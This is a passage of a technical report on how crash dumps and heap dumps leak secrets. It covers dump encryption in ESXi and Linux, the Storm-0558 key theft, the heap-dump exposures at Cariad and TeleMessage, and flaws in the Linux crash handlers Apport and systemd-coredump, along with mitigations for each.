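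The manual recommends causing a deliberate crash to test the setup. That seems like good advice for Windows too, because Windows quietly disables dumps when the key is wrong.

### VMware's host keys

ESXi is VMware's hypervisor for servers. Since version 6.5, it has encrypted the dumps of any host with encryption mode turned on. VMware calls them all core dumps, including those of the hypervisor's own kernel.

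According to VMware, ESXi encrypts a dump with a symmetric key rather than a public key. The host already holds this key in memory, and usually gets it from a key server or from vCenter Server, the program that manages ESXi hosts. In version 6.5, this host key protected every dump. Since version 6.7, ESXi has used an encrypted virtual machine's own key for that machine's dump, so someone who obtains only the host key cannot read that dump.

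The host loses its keys when it restarts, and the key provider normally sends them back. ESXi logs the identifier of the key it used for each dump, which helps an administrator find the right key. If the host had a custom key that differs from the one vCenter Server sends, nobody can decrypt or re-encrypt the dump on that host, so VMware advises against custom keys.

The dumps of vCenter Server itself are not encrypted. VMware suggests protecting that system and perhaps turning its dumps off.

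VMware's support engineers do not have the customer's keys, so an encrypted dump is useless to them at first. *Gathering core dump files when encryption is enabled* (2017) explains the original solution:

1. The customer chooses a password when collecting a support bundle, the package of logs and dumps that VMware asks for after a serious error.

2. ESXi re-encrypts the dumps with a new "incident key" and adds that key to the bundle, wrapped under the password.

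3. The customer sends the bundle and shares the password with VMware, which can then decrypt the dumps on its own machines.

This keeps the dump encrypted during the upload, and the customer never has to reveal the host key. It works only if the customer uses a strong password and sends it separately from the bundle.

VMware's documented procedure leaves more of the work to the customer. Support engineers start with the logs and may then ask the customer to decrypt the dumps. The customer unpacks the bundle, decrypts each dump with `crypto-util`, deletes the encrypted versions, repacks the bundle and removes any files that contain confidential information. That last step is difficult with a dump, because the secrets are inside the file the engineers need.

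Broadcom, which now owns VMware, gives a shorter procedure for ESXi 7 and later. Its *Encrypted core dump following ESXi host PSOD* tells the customer to decrypt the dump on the host and says the result "can be safely uploaded". That is doubtful, since the decrypted file has no encryption of its own. Dell's *vSphere*, a guide to running ESXi on Dell hardware, warns that decrypted dumps may expose customer data and says to delete them after making the support bundle, but a plaintext copy remains in the bundle. The older method with the incident key seems clearly better for any dump that might hold valuable keys.

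### Saving a Linux kernel dump to an encrypted disk

Conrad Meyer, a reviewer, argued that FreeBSD should send dumps through GELI, its existing disk encryption layer, instead of adding a separate system to encrypt them. Supporters of the public-key design replied that the kernel bypasses GELI when it dumps memory, partly so that it can still write a dump if GELI itself has crashed. They also wanted to be able to send an encrypted dump to another server that held the private key. Meyer thought GELI could be made to do the same. Another reviewer thought work this complicated belonged in "a mechanism like kexec", the Linux facility that kdump uses to start its second kernel.

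Because kdump starts a fresh kernel after a crash, Linux can use its normal disk encryption to save the dump. The standard format, LUKS, encrypts the disk with a random volume key and stores copies of that key in the disk's header, each encrypted with a key derived from a passphrase. Some machines instead use a TPM, a security chip that can be set to release a key only if the machine has started the expected software.

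In *Support kdump with LUKS encryption by reusing LUKS volume keys* (2025), Coiby Xu of Red Hat describes two obstacles to unlocking such a disk after a crash. First, there may be nobody at the machine to type the passphrase. Second, in a confidential virtual machine, the owner cannot trust the virtual keyboard, and the TPM may not release the key to the second kernel.

The other obstacle is memory. LUKS2, the current version, derives keys with Argon2, which deliberately uses a lot of memory to make it harder for attackers to test many passphrases at once. With LUKS, kdump needs about 1,300 MB of reserved memory, but Fedora, a Linux distribution, reserves only 256 MB on machines with 4 to 64 GB. Reserving 1,300 MB would take almost a third of a 4 GB machine's memory away from the normal kernel.

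Xu's patches avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the volume key, so that the second kernel needs neither a passphrase nor Argon2. The copy goes through five steps:

1. When the machine starts, systemd unlocks the disk with the passphrase or the TPM. It puts a copy of the volume key in a keyring, a store for keys inside the kernel, where the copy expires after a set time.

2. A setup program for kdump creates an entry under `/sys/kernel/config/crash_dm_crypt_keys` for each disk key that the second kernel will need. The entry identifies the key but does not contain it.

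3. The first kernel loads the second kernel's startup files into reserved memory and copies the listed keys there.

4. After a crash, the second kernel starts. Its startup software has it move the keys from reserved memory into a keyring, then uses the volume key to unlock the disk.

5. The second kernel writes the dump to the disk, and the machine restarts normally.

The copy of the key in the keyring can expire soon after startup, but *crash_dump* (Xu, 2025) acknowledges that the copy in reserved memory has to remain for as long as the machine might crash. The kernel protects this second copy by putting it at a random place in the reserved area and marking the memory pages that hold it as not present, so an attempt to read them through their usual addresses causes an error.

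These measures should protect against many bugs that let an attacker read kernel memory at a chosen address. They cannot stop an attacker who controls the kernel, because the kernel can reverse the marking, and does so when it needs to replace the second kernel. The extra risk is small if the dump goes to a disk the machine already uses, since the kernel keeps that disk's volume key in ordinary memory anyway. The risk is greater for a disk that would otherwise stay locked.

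The x86 patches went into Linux 6.16 through *Merge tag 'mm-nonmm-stable-2025-05-31-15-28'* (2025), along with documentation that limits the feature to 64-bit x86 processors. The feature is off by default, so whoever builds the kernel has to turn on `CONFIG_CRASH_DM_CRYPT`.

In February 2026, Xu posted the fifth version of patches for ARM64 and PowerPC processors (Xu 2026, *kdump*). The patches use the device tree, a description of the hardware that the second kernel reads at startup, to pass it the location of the keys. They delete the entry once the kernel has read it. Reviewers approved the patches in March and April. One reviewer, Sourabh Jain, also found that the existing code could free the same memory twice if loading the keys failed, which can corrupt the kernel's memory. Andrew Morton agreed, and Xu promised a fix.

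The new patches probably reached users in Linux 7.1. That version began taking new features on April 12 (Corbet, 2026, *The first half of the 7.1 merge window*). By May 1, Xu (2026, *Documentation*) had cited the ARM64 and PowerPC change as already in the code and asked to add both processors to the manual. Xu sent another version of that request on July 28, so the manual was still out of date then.

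### Who can read the dump

| | Public key (Windows, FreeBSD) | Host key (ESXi) | Disk key (Linux with LUKS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt it | The holder of the private key | Anyone who can get the key from the host or the key provider | Anyone who can unlock the disk |
| What a stolen disk yields | An encrypted dump and a wrapped key | An encrypted dump | An encrypted disk |
| What an attacker gains by controlling the kernel before the crash | Possibly the next dump, but not earlier ones | Dumps under any key in the host's memory | Every dump on the disk |
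| What happens to a copy sent elsewhere | It stays encrypted | It stays encrypted until someone decrypts it for support | It is in plaintext |

All three designs work well against someone who steals only the disk, but they may be weaker against someone who takes a whole Linux machine. If the TPM unlocks the disk without a passphrase, the machine will start normally, and only its login screen and file permissions will protect the dumps.

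An attacker who controls the kernel can read current memory directly, so encrypting dumps can't hide it. The designs differ in how much else the attacker gets. On FreeBSD, the symmetric key is in memory once `dumpon` runs, so an attacker could copy it and later decrypt the next dump without the private key. On Windows, an attacker with administrator rights could replace the public key or turn encryption off, although a guarded host would then fail its next check. In both systems, dumps from before the last restart should stay secret because the machine no longer has their keys, whereas the LUKS volume key decrypts both old and new dumps.

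The weak point of the public-key design is the private key. If a company uses one key pair for a thousand servers, a thief who gets the private key can read all their dumps, and losing the key makes those dumps unreadable. Under both FreeBSD's manual and Microsoft's instructions, the private key stays off the servers, but this doesn't help if engineers pass the key around to open dumps themselves.

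Disk encryption protects a dump only while the dump is on the encrypted disk. The kernel decrypts each block when a program reads it, so a copy command writes plaintext to its destination. If an engineer copies a dump from a LUKS disk to an unencrypted laptop, or attaches it to a support request, the copy has no protection. The copy may also contain the original disk's volume key, because the crashed kernel was using that key. Anyone who had the copy and later obtained the disk could use the key to unlock it.

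An administrator can combine the two approaches on Linux. The second kernel can run ordinary programs, so it could encrypt the dump with a public-key program before saving it. Alternatively, the first kernel could encrypt the file after the restart. The file would then stay encrypted on its way to another machine, until an engineer decrypts it to open it in a debugger.

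## Dumps in debugging environments and on open servers (2021 to 2025)

Engineers rarely open a dump on the machine that crashed. A production server often has no debugger, no symbol files and little spare disk space, and many engineers who could diagnose the crash have no account on it. So operators move the dump, and each move tends to give more people access to the memory. The table shows a typical path.

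| Where the dump is | Who can usually read it | How long it may stay | Where more copies may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production server | Administrators and sometimes the service's own account | Until the crash handler deletes it | The server's backups |
| Shared storage | Anyone with access to the folder, often several teams | Until someone sets a deletion rule | Snapshots and copies in other data centres |
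| Debugging server | Every engineer with an account there | Until someone closes the bug, or longer | Files that engineers extract from the dump |
| Engineer's computer | The engineer, the IT department and any malware on the machine | Until the engineer remembers to delete it | Laptop backups and synchronised folders |
| Vendor's support desk | The vendor's support staff and developers | As long as the vendor's rules allow | Support tickets and the vendor's backups |

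Deleting a dump from one system doesn't delete the copies elsewhere. Suppose a company deletes dumps from its debugging server after 7 days, but backs up the server every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. The last backup that includes the dump dates from day 7, so the company still has the secrets until day 97. If an engineer has sent the dump to a vendor, the vendor has to delete that copy.

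Long before the cases below, Sun Microsystems warned its firewall customers that a kernel crash dump contains the machine's cryptographic secrets. The warning, in Oracle's *SunScreen 3.2 Release Notes*, says that sending a dump out for analysis means "giving your local secret to the analyst". It also tells customers to treat every backup made while the dump file existed as a possible source of the secret. The notes describe finding the secret in the file as difficult but possible, though the search methods that Halderman and colleagues later published often make it easy.

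### The Storm-0558 intrusion

The most famous example of a key leaking through a debugging environment is unproven. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents for the US government, links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

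The group got in with a stolen signing key. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a short message that identifies the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail server accepts the token if the signature is valid. Anyone with the private key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing a password.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have opened company or government mailboxes, but the mail system did not check which kind of account a key was for. The key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

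The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this. The company replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped entirely after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active.

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on June 15, 2023, and told Microsoft the next day. By June 27, Microsoft had established that someone was forging tokens with the key and had disabled it. It did not yet know how the group had got the key.

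### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave the following account:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a dump of the failed process.

2. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove secrets from such dumps. A race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of separate operations, left the key in this one, and Microsoft's systems did not detect it.

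3. Staff believed the dump was free of keys. It went from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Credential scanners missed the key there too, which is unsurprising if it was in binary form.

4. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

5. The group took the key from the dump. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show this, but called it "the most probable mechanism".

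Microsoft presented only the last step as uncertain, but the press treated the whole account as settled. TechTarget, for example, published *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, and later added a note about the correction but kept the headline.

Microsoft corrected the post on March 12, 2024, in an update at the top of the same page. It had not found any dump that contained the key. It also revised its account of the race condition, saying that it had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment but not whether the dump contained the key. The original post had described the transfer of the dump as a fact, but the update said only that Microsoft's rules had not prohibited such a transfer, so it "could have happened".

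The change to the race condition matters because the race had been Microsoft's only explanation for how the key got past the software that removes secrets, and Microsoft gave no other in the update. Further down the page, the original list of repairs still includes fixing a race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps".

According to the Review Board, Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, and told the Board so in November 2023. It corrected the post four months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

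| Part of the account | Microsoft in September 2023 | Position after the correction and the Board's report |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 forged tokens with the 2016 key | Fact | Established |
| The group used an engineer's account in 2021 | Fact | Established; the intrusion lasted from April to August |
| The signing system crashed in April 2021 | Fact | Not withdrawn |
| The dump contained the key | Fact | Hypothesis; Microsoft has found no such dump |
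| The dump went to the debugging environment | Fact | Possible, because no rule prohibited it |
| The group took the key from the dump | Most probable explanation | Hypothesis, with no logs or other evidence |
| The 2021 intrusion led to the one in 2023 | Assumed | Microsoft believes so but has no direct evidence |

### How likely the dump theory is

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that the attacker had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. It assigned teams to each hypothesis to try to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The investigation was still going on nine months after the discovery.

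The case for the dump theory rests largely on the 2021 intrusion. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the group copied a login token and used it to pose as the engineer. It looked for documents on identity systems and on how Microsoft manages its cloud. These subjects are relevant to the stolen key, but Microsoft connects the intrusion to the key mainly because it knows of no other time that the group entered its network.

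The failure to find the dump counts against the theory, though perhaps not heavily. Microsoft knew which key the group had used, so it could search its network for that exact key, which is much more reliable than scanning for unknown ones. But the search began in 2023, so it would have missed a dump from 2021 if someone had since deleted it.

Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises*, argues that the correction moves the crash-dump theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". The Board reports that Microsoft had come to consider the theory no more probable than the others. Yet in the update, Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" was still that staff mistakes let the key out of the secure environment and the group then accessed it in a debugging environment. These positions are compatible only if the key might have left in something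 other than a crash dump, which the update's wording allows.

Uren's assessment seems about right. The case is good evidence for the more modest claim that Microsoft could not rule the theory out. In 2021 its rules allowed a dump from its signing system to go to the corporate network, and two years later it had no logs it could check to see whether anyone had taken one.

### Heap dumps that anyone could download

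Two later cases, both involving heap dumps, have much better evidence. Anyone on the internet could request a copy of the server's memory, so neither case required a crash or a transfer to a debugging environment.

Many Java web applications use a framework called Spring Boot. One of its components, Actuator, provides web addresses for monitoring an application. A request to the address ending in `/heapdump` makes the application write a heap dump and send it back as a download. Engineers use these dumps to investigate memory problems, but an attacker can download them too if the address is open to the internet and does not require a login.

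#### Volkswagen and Cariad

Cariad is the Volkswagen Group's software company. In late 2024, an anonymous source told the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German association of hackers, that data on the group's electric cars was accessible online. Flüpke and Kreil, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk at the club's congress that December, retraced the route to the data:

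1. A free tool lists the subdomains of a website, which often belong to separate applications.

2. Another search tries common addresses on each of them. One application answered at `/actuator/heapdump`.

3. `strings`, a standard program that prints the readable text in a file, finds a client ID and a client secret in the dump. These are in effect a username and password for software.

4. The identity service exchanges the ID and secret for an access token.

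The dump also contained credentials for the Amazon cloud storage that held the vehicle data, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. Steevens lists both kinds of credential in *Comment on the VW data breach*.

A single heap dump therefore led to far more data than the application could have held in memory. Flüpke and Kreil counted more than 15 million vehicle registration records, more than 600,000 customer records and 9.5 TB of status messages. The messages included locations for 807,357 vehicles, accurate to about 10 cm for 468,721 of them and about 10 km for the rest. The more precise coordinates were enough to show where a driver lived, worked or took their children to school.

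According to Evertiq, Volkswagen said that the CCC had to bypass several security mechanisms, which took expertise and considerable time, and combine different data sets. The CCC did have to combine data sets, since names and locations were in separate collections. Volkswagen's other claims are hard to accept given the steps above, because all the tools were free and someone with valid credentials can get through an access check without bypassing it.

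Cariad told the press that it had no sign of access by anyone other than the CCC, though its analysis was not yet complete. heise online reports that Cariad responded within hours and closed the gap. But Flüpke and Kreil found that it had forgotten to disable one of the compromised passwords. Closing the address stopped new downloads of the heap dump, but anyone who already had a copy could still have used that password.

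#### TeleMessage

The Israeli company TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other messaging apps that archived every message for the customer. Its Signal app became known in May 2025, when a photograph showed Mike Waltz, the outgoing US national security adviser, using it. Within days, a hacker told the journalist Micah Lee about breaking into the company's archive server.

*How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025) describes how a hacker broke into TeleMessage's archive server in 15 to 20 minutes. The hacker noticed that another TeleMessage site handled passwords badly and guessed that the company's security was poor overall. The hacker then ran a tool that tries common addresses and found `/management/heapdump` on the archive server. Each request to that address returned a new file of about 150 MB.

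The hacker requested the address repeatedly on May 4. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that shares leaked data and includes Lee as a member, later gave the files to journalists and researchers. *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (Lee, 2025) describes 2,729 heap dumps totaling 384 GB. Lee extracted 60,012 messages from them after removing most of the duplicates. That is only about 22 per dump, because each dump held fragments of whatever the server was processing at the time. An attacker can keep downloading new snapshots of memory from an open address, rather than getting only the one in a crash dump.

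Of these messages, 36,388 were in plaintext, although TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. The other 23,624 were encrypted or appeared to be. A server that passes on encrypted messages without decrypting them has no plaintext in memory to leak, which is an exception to the rule that encryption does not protect data in memory. This protection fails if the dump also contains the decryption key. Lee's *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access* (2025) reports private keys in the files, but Lee had not found out what they were for.

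The dumps also contained usernames and plaintext passwords. The hacker used some of these to log in to the archive site and found a list of what appeared to be 747 employees of US Customs and Border Protection. As at Cariad, credentials in the dump gave access to data outside it.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025) states that attackers exploited an exposed heap dump address on TeleMessage's service in May 2025. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-48927* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on July 1 and set a July 22 deadline for action. TeleMessage had already taken the server offline.

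The flaw has a severity score of only 5.3 out of 10, according to the security company Aviatrix. The score is a poor guide to the damage, which depends on what is in memory when someone downloads a dump of it.

Newer versions of Spring Boot disable the address by default, according to Apostol (2025, *Signal App Clone 'TeleMessage' Vulnerability Exploit Could Expose Passwords*). Older configurations remain in use, and an operator can turn the address back on. Ullrich's 2026 report on scans for heap dumps suggests that attackers still expect to find some. No leak from 2026 seems to be as well documented as these two. Aviatrix describes an attack that starts with an exposed heap dump and ends with stolen data, but this appears to be a general scenario.

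An operator can check for this mistake in a few minutes by requesting the usual addresses from outside the company's network. If engineers need the function, the operator can restrict it to an internal network and require a login.

### Keeping dumps inside production

Microsoft says it now prohibits staff from removing crash dumps from the production environment. Before the intrusion, it had a policy that keys should not leave production, which worked only if someone could tell whether a file contained a key. A ban on moving dumps is easier to follow because staff only have to recognise a dump.

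The ban also keeps the dump under the same controls as the running system. Microsoft's production staff go through background checks and use dedicated accounts, secured workstations and hardware login devices. They get access only when they need it, and cannot use email or browse the web from the production environment. A dump on the corporate network loses most of this protection.

A written rule may not be enough to keep dumps inside a secure environment. In Microsoft's corrected account, the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, which suggests that some automatic control existed and could fail. A company could also block large outgoing transfers from the machines that store dumps, so that one mistake by a person or program does not release a dump.

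Engineers then have to work inside the boundary. For most crashes, an automatic tool there can read the dump and send out only the list of function calls. For a difficult bug, an engineer can get temporary access to a debugging machine inside production, without moving the dump. The company has to bring the symbol files and tools to that machine. It should also keep the machine apart from the servers that hold keys, or more people will have a way to reach those servers.

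Text that leaves the boundary also needs checking, because some debuggers print the values passed to each function, and these could include a password or an access token. But a few pages of text are much easier to check than several gigabytes of memory.

This arrangement makes it harder to get help from a vendor, whose engineers may need the whole dump. The customer can run the vendor's commands and return the results, or let a support engineer watch a debugging session, though both are slow. If the customer sends the dump anyway, encryption protects it in transit, but Sun's warning still applies once the analyst opens it.

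### Deleting dumps and keeping logs

A short retention period limits how many dumps an intruder can find. It has to cover every copy, including backups, so the simplest approach is to store dumps on a disk that the backup system skips. If that disk fails, the company can usually do without the old dumps.

Companies should keep access logs much longer than the dumps themselves. If a company deletes a dump after a week, the log may be the only way to learn later whether someone copied it. The log should record who opened or copied each dump and where any copies went. It would also help to record which keys the process was using when it crashed.

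The Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to their identity systems and the private keys in them, and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. Microsoft disabled the 2016 key in June 2023, so under this rule it would have kept the logs from 2021 until at least June 2025. The recommendation does not mention dumps, but a dump from a signing system could contain the same keys, so access to it should also be logged and those logs kept for the same period.

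### Replacing keys after a dump is exposed

If someone outside the trusted group may have read a dump, the safest course is to replace every secret the process could have held. Searching the dump and replacing only the secrets found is riskier, because the search may miss a binary key. Replacing a secret also means disabling the old one, which Cariad failed to do for one password.

| Secret in the dump | What the company should do | What it cannot undo |
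|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Make every service reject the key, and end sessions that began with forged tokens | The attacker keeps anything already read |
| Password or cloud credential | Disable the old one and issue a new one | The attacker keeps any data already downloaded |
| Data encryption key | Encrypt the data again under a new key and delete the old version | The old key still opens any encrypted copy the attacker has |

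The leak in the last row is the hardest to contain. A mail server can refuse a stolen signing key, but an attacker who decrypts a file on their own computer doesn't need any server to accept the key. If the data stays valuable for years, the company has to prevent the attacker from ever having both the key and the encrypted file.

Regular key replacement helps even if nobody notices a leak. The Board suggests replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. If Storm-0558 stole the key during the 2021 intrusion, the key still worked more than 20 months later. With monthly replacement, it would have stopped working by the autumn of 2021, whether it came from a crash dump or somewhere else. Automation matters because Microsoft stopped replacing keys by hand after this was linked to an outage.

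The Board also recommends limiting what a stolen key can do. A company can use a separate key for each customer, or keep a record of every token it issues and reject any token not in it. The second method would have stopped Storm-0558's forged tokens even though their signatures were valid. Google has adopted this method for as much of its identity system as possible. The method does not work for outside services that rely on the company's tokens, because they cannot check the record.

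### Where Microsoft keeps its signing keys now

The most thorough solution is to keep the key out of the memory that a dump would copy. In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had updated its consumer and business identity systems to generate, store and automatically replace signing keys in hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. This addresses two of the Board's main criticisms, insecure storage and the lack of automatic replacement.

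Microsoft's progress report *Securing our future* (April 2025) adds that the keys are protected by virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates part of a machine's memory from the rest of the system. By then Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the business one. In a later summary that refers to its November 2025 report, Microsoft says that about 95% of the virtual machines that sign business tokens have moved.

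How much this protects against dumps depends on where signing happens. If the hardware module makes every signature itself, a dump of the signing service cannot contain the private key. The Board accepted that such modules may be too slow or impractical at very large scale, and some companies may need to release keys to other isolated systems. Microsoft's use of isolated memory and confidential virtual machines suggests that some of its keys may be in a virtual machine's memory during signing. If so, a dump written by that machine's own kernel could still contain them.

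## Flaws in Linux crash handlers and the kernel redesign (2015 to 2026)

Keeping a dump on the machine that crashed protects it only if the software there lets only the right people read it. On most Linux systems, the crash handler controls this access. Ubuntu uses Apport, while Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and many others use systemd-coredump. Since 2015, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in these programs that let an ordinary user obtain secrets or take over the machine.

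### Why a crash handler is a risky program

The kernel sends a crashed process's memory to the handler through a pipe, but leaves the handler to work out who may read it. Brauner (2025), in *[PATCH v8 0/9] coredump*, quotes the setting that systemd used to register its handler:

`|/usr/lib/systemd/systemd-coredump %P %u %g %s %t %c %h`

The kernel replaces these codes with the crashed process's number, user and group, the signal, the time, the size limit and the machine's name. The handler looks up anything else, such as whether the program had special rights, in `/proc`, where the kernel provides a directory of information about each process, named by its number.

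The memory always comes from the process that crashed, but the directory describes whichever process has that process ID when the handler reads it. A user can kill the crashed process while the handler is still starting. If Linux then gives the ID to another process, the handler applies the second process's access rights to the first one's memory.

Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, lists other problems with this design. The kernel starts the handler with full privileges, which the handler must then give up safely. It also starts the handler without the usual output and error streams, which has caused bugs in code that assumed they were there. Because the handler is not a child of any ordinary process, the service manager can't wait for it or control it like other services.

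The dump is also a risk because whoever crashed the program may have chosen some of the bytes in its memory. A handler that extracts a stack trace has to interpret those bytes, and a bug in that code could let an attacker take over the handler. systemd reduces this risk by having a privileged handler run only briefly and pass the dump to a separate service with fewer rights, which analyses and saves it. The systemd project recommends the same approach for other handlers. systemd-coredump also applies the core size limit, so `LimitCORE=0` does prevent it from saving a service's dump.

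Splitting the work limits the damage from a malicious dump, but the handler can still give an ordinary user access to the wrong file.

### Ten flaws in two handlers

*Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025), an advisory from the security company Qualys, describes two new flaws and refers to eight older ones. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly reported security flaw.

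| Flaw | Handler | Cause | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2015-1318 | Apport | Handling of containers | Tavis Ormandy |
| CVE-2015-1325 | Apport | Reused process number | Philip Pettersson |
| CVE-2017-14180 | Apport | Handling of containers | Sander Bos |
| CVE-2019-11483 | Apport | Handling of containers | Sander Bos |
| CVE-2019-15790 | Apport | Reused process number | Kevin Backhouse |
| CVE-2020-15702 | Apport | Reused process number | Ryota Shiga |
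| CVE-2021-25684 | Apport | Reused process number | Itai Greenhut |
| CVE-2022-4415 | systemd-coredump | No check for privileged programs | Matthias Gerstner |
| CVE-2025-5054 | Apport | Reused process number, in the code for containers | Qualys |
| CVE-2025-4598 | systemd-coredump | Reused process number; dumpable flag ignored | Qualys |

According to Qualys, the most common attack on Apport was to make it write a core file with contents the attacker had chosen into a root-owned directory, much as Truscott and Ellis had described in 1981. Apport's developers stopped this by making it write every core file to one fixed directory.

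Reused process numbers were harder to deal with, and Apport's developers eventually added three defences. Apport now opens the crashed process's directory immediately and reads everything through that one handle. It also checks that the process started before Apport did and that the process's owner has not changed. Qualys found that the start-time check adds no security, because an attacker can replace the crashed process before Apport starts.

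### Dumps of privileged programs in systemd-coredump

Until December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read all their core files, including those of set-user-ID programs they had started. A user could crash `su`, the command for switching to another account, and read password hashes from its dump. Mode 2 of `suid_dumpable` reserves such dumps for root, but the kernel can set permissions only on files it writes itself, so the handler has to set them when the dump is piped to it.

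The developers fixed this by checking a record under `/proc` of how the program started. The user could read the dump if the program's real and effective user IDs matched, its real and effective group IDs matched, and the kernel had not marked it as privileged. Otherwise, only root could read it.

The sixth edition of Unix had compared user IDs in much the same way. The new check had two weaknesses. The record could belong to a different process if the process ID had been reused. The record also described the program only as it was when it started, so it did not show whether the program had since changed its identity.

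The 2022 flaw can remain on machines that nobody updates. When the security researcher Solar Designer tried to reproduce the 2025 flaw on Fedora 34, the test triggered the 2022 flaw instead.

### What Qualys recovered in 2025

On May 29, 2025, Qualys published the two flaws it had found. Apport handled crashes inside containers before running the checks described above. If a process in an attacker's container took over the process ID of a crashed privileged program, Apport would send that program's dump into the container. systemd-coredump had no protection against a reused process ID.

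Qualys tested both flaws on `unix_chkpwd`, a privileged program that checks passwords and comes with most Linux distributions. Qualys recovered password hashes on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41. The attack on Ubuntu almost always produced some hashes, and sometimes the whole shadow file.

The Apport attack could reach only the first 64 KB of a dump, because that was all the pipe held when the attacker killed the crashed process. This limit made small programs such as `unix_chkpwd` easier targets. Qualys thought that larger ones such as `su` and `sudo` might also be vulnerable, but had not tried them.

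While working on these flaws, Qualys found a simpler attack on systemd-coredump that did not require replacing a process. Some background programs, including the part of the OpenSSH server that runs a login session, start as root and then switch to a user's identity. The kernel changes the dumpable flag when they switch, but the setting quoted above lacks `%d`, the code that passes the flag to the handler, so systemd-coredump did not take it into account. Its own check compared the user IDs the program had started with, which matched because both were root's. The user could therefore crash the program and read its memory.

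This is essentially the flaw that Martin Rex reported in the Solaris FTP server in 1996. The Linux kernel had used the dumpable flag to fix it for core files, but the flaw came back because a crash handler did not use the flag.

From the OpenSSH session program, a systemd login helper and the job scheduler cron, Qualys recovered:

- half of the SSH server's private Ed25519 host key, which proves the server's identity to people who connect
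- password hashes from the shadow file
- other users' scheduled jobs
- memory addresses and random check values that help protect programs from attack

Half a key may not be enough to impersonate the server. The secret part of an Ed25519 key is 32 bytes long, so an attacker missing 16 of them would have up to 2^128 possibilities to try, which is far too many. But Qualys said that the attack could certainly be improved and that other programs would leak other secrets.

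### Which systems were affected

According to Qualys, the Apport flaw affects every Ubuntu release since 16.04, and the systemd-coredump flaw affects Fedora 40 and 41 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. Debian was safe by default because it has no crash handler unless an administrator installs one.

Solar Designer tried to reproduce the systemd-coredump flaw on Rocky Linux 9.5, a free rebuild of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, using a partial reconstruction of the attack. The attempt produced many dumps of `unix_chkpwd`, but none that the ordinary user could read. Red Hat nevertheless confirmed that versions 9 and 10 of its system were affected.

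CIQ's *systemd coredump* later reported breaking into a standard Rocky Linux 9.6 machine in under five seconds and cracking weak passwords immediately. CIQ sells a hardened version of Rocky Linux, so it has an interest in making the standard one look bad, but the result fits Red Hat's confirmation. According to CIQ, Oracle released a fix on the day of the disclosure, but Enterprise Linux 9 was still unfixed more than two months later. Debian's *systemd 252.38 1~deb12u1.debdiff* (2025) contains an update, dated the day of the disclosure, that changes the `core_pattern` line.

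Until a fix was available, Qualys advised administrators to set `suid_dumpable` to 0. That is the kernel's default, so the affected distributions must have changed it, probably to get dumps of privileged programs for debugging. Setting it back to 0 disabled those dumps.

### Checking the flag and the process

For a lasting repair, the handler must check the dumpable flag from `%d` every time it decides whether an ordinary user may read a dump. It must also use `%F`, a new code that gives it a pidfd for the crashed process. A pidfd is a handle that keeps referring to the same process even if that process ends and another takes its process ID, so the handler can detect the replacement.

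| Repair | If another process takes the number | If a service has switched to the user's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying `%d` | Only root can read the dump, provided that all of the handler's code obeys the flag | Only root can read the dump |
| Checking `%F` | The handler detects the replacement | No effect, because the process is the right one |
| Setting `suid_dumpable` to 0 | The kernel makes no dump of a privileged program | The kernel makes no dump |

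The flag alone would have prevented most of the harm, since the kernel passes the handler the value for the process that actually crashed. The pidfd is still useful because a handler reads other information under `/proc`, such as which container a process belongs to, and CVE-2025-5054 depended on the handler getting that wrong.

Brauner wrote the `%F` feature while the flaws were still secret, and it became part of Linux 6.16. Soon after the disclosure, Brauner adapted it for six older kernel versions, from 5.4 to 6.12. The 4.x kernels appeared to lack the pidfd code it needs. Brauner suggested a custom patch for them, but doubted that the developers of Apport or systemd-coredump would support it.

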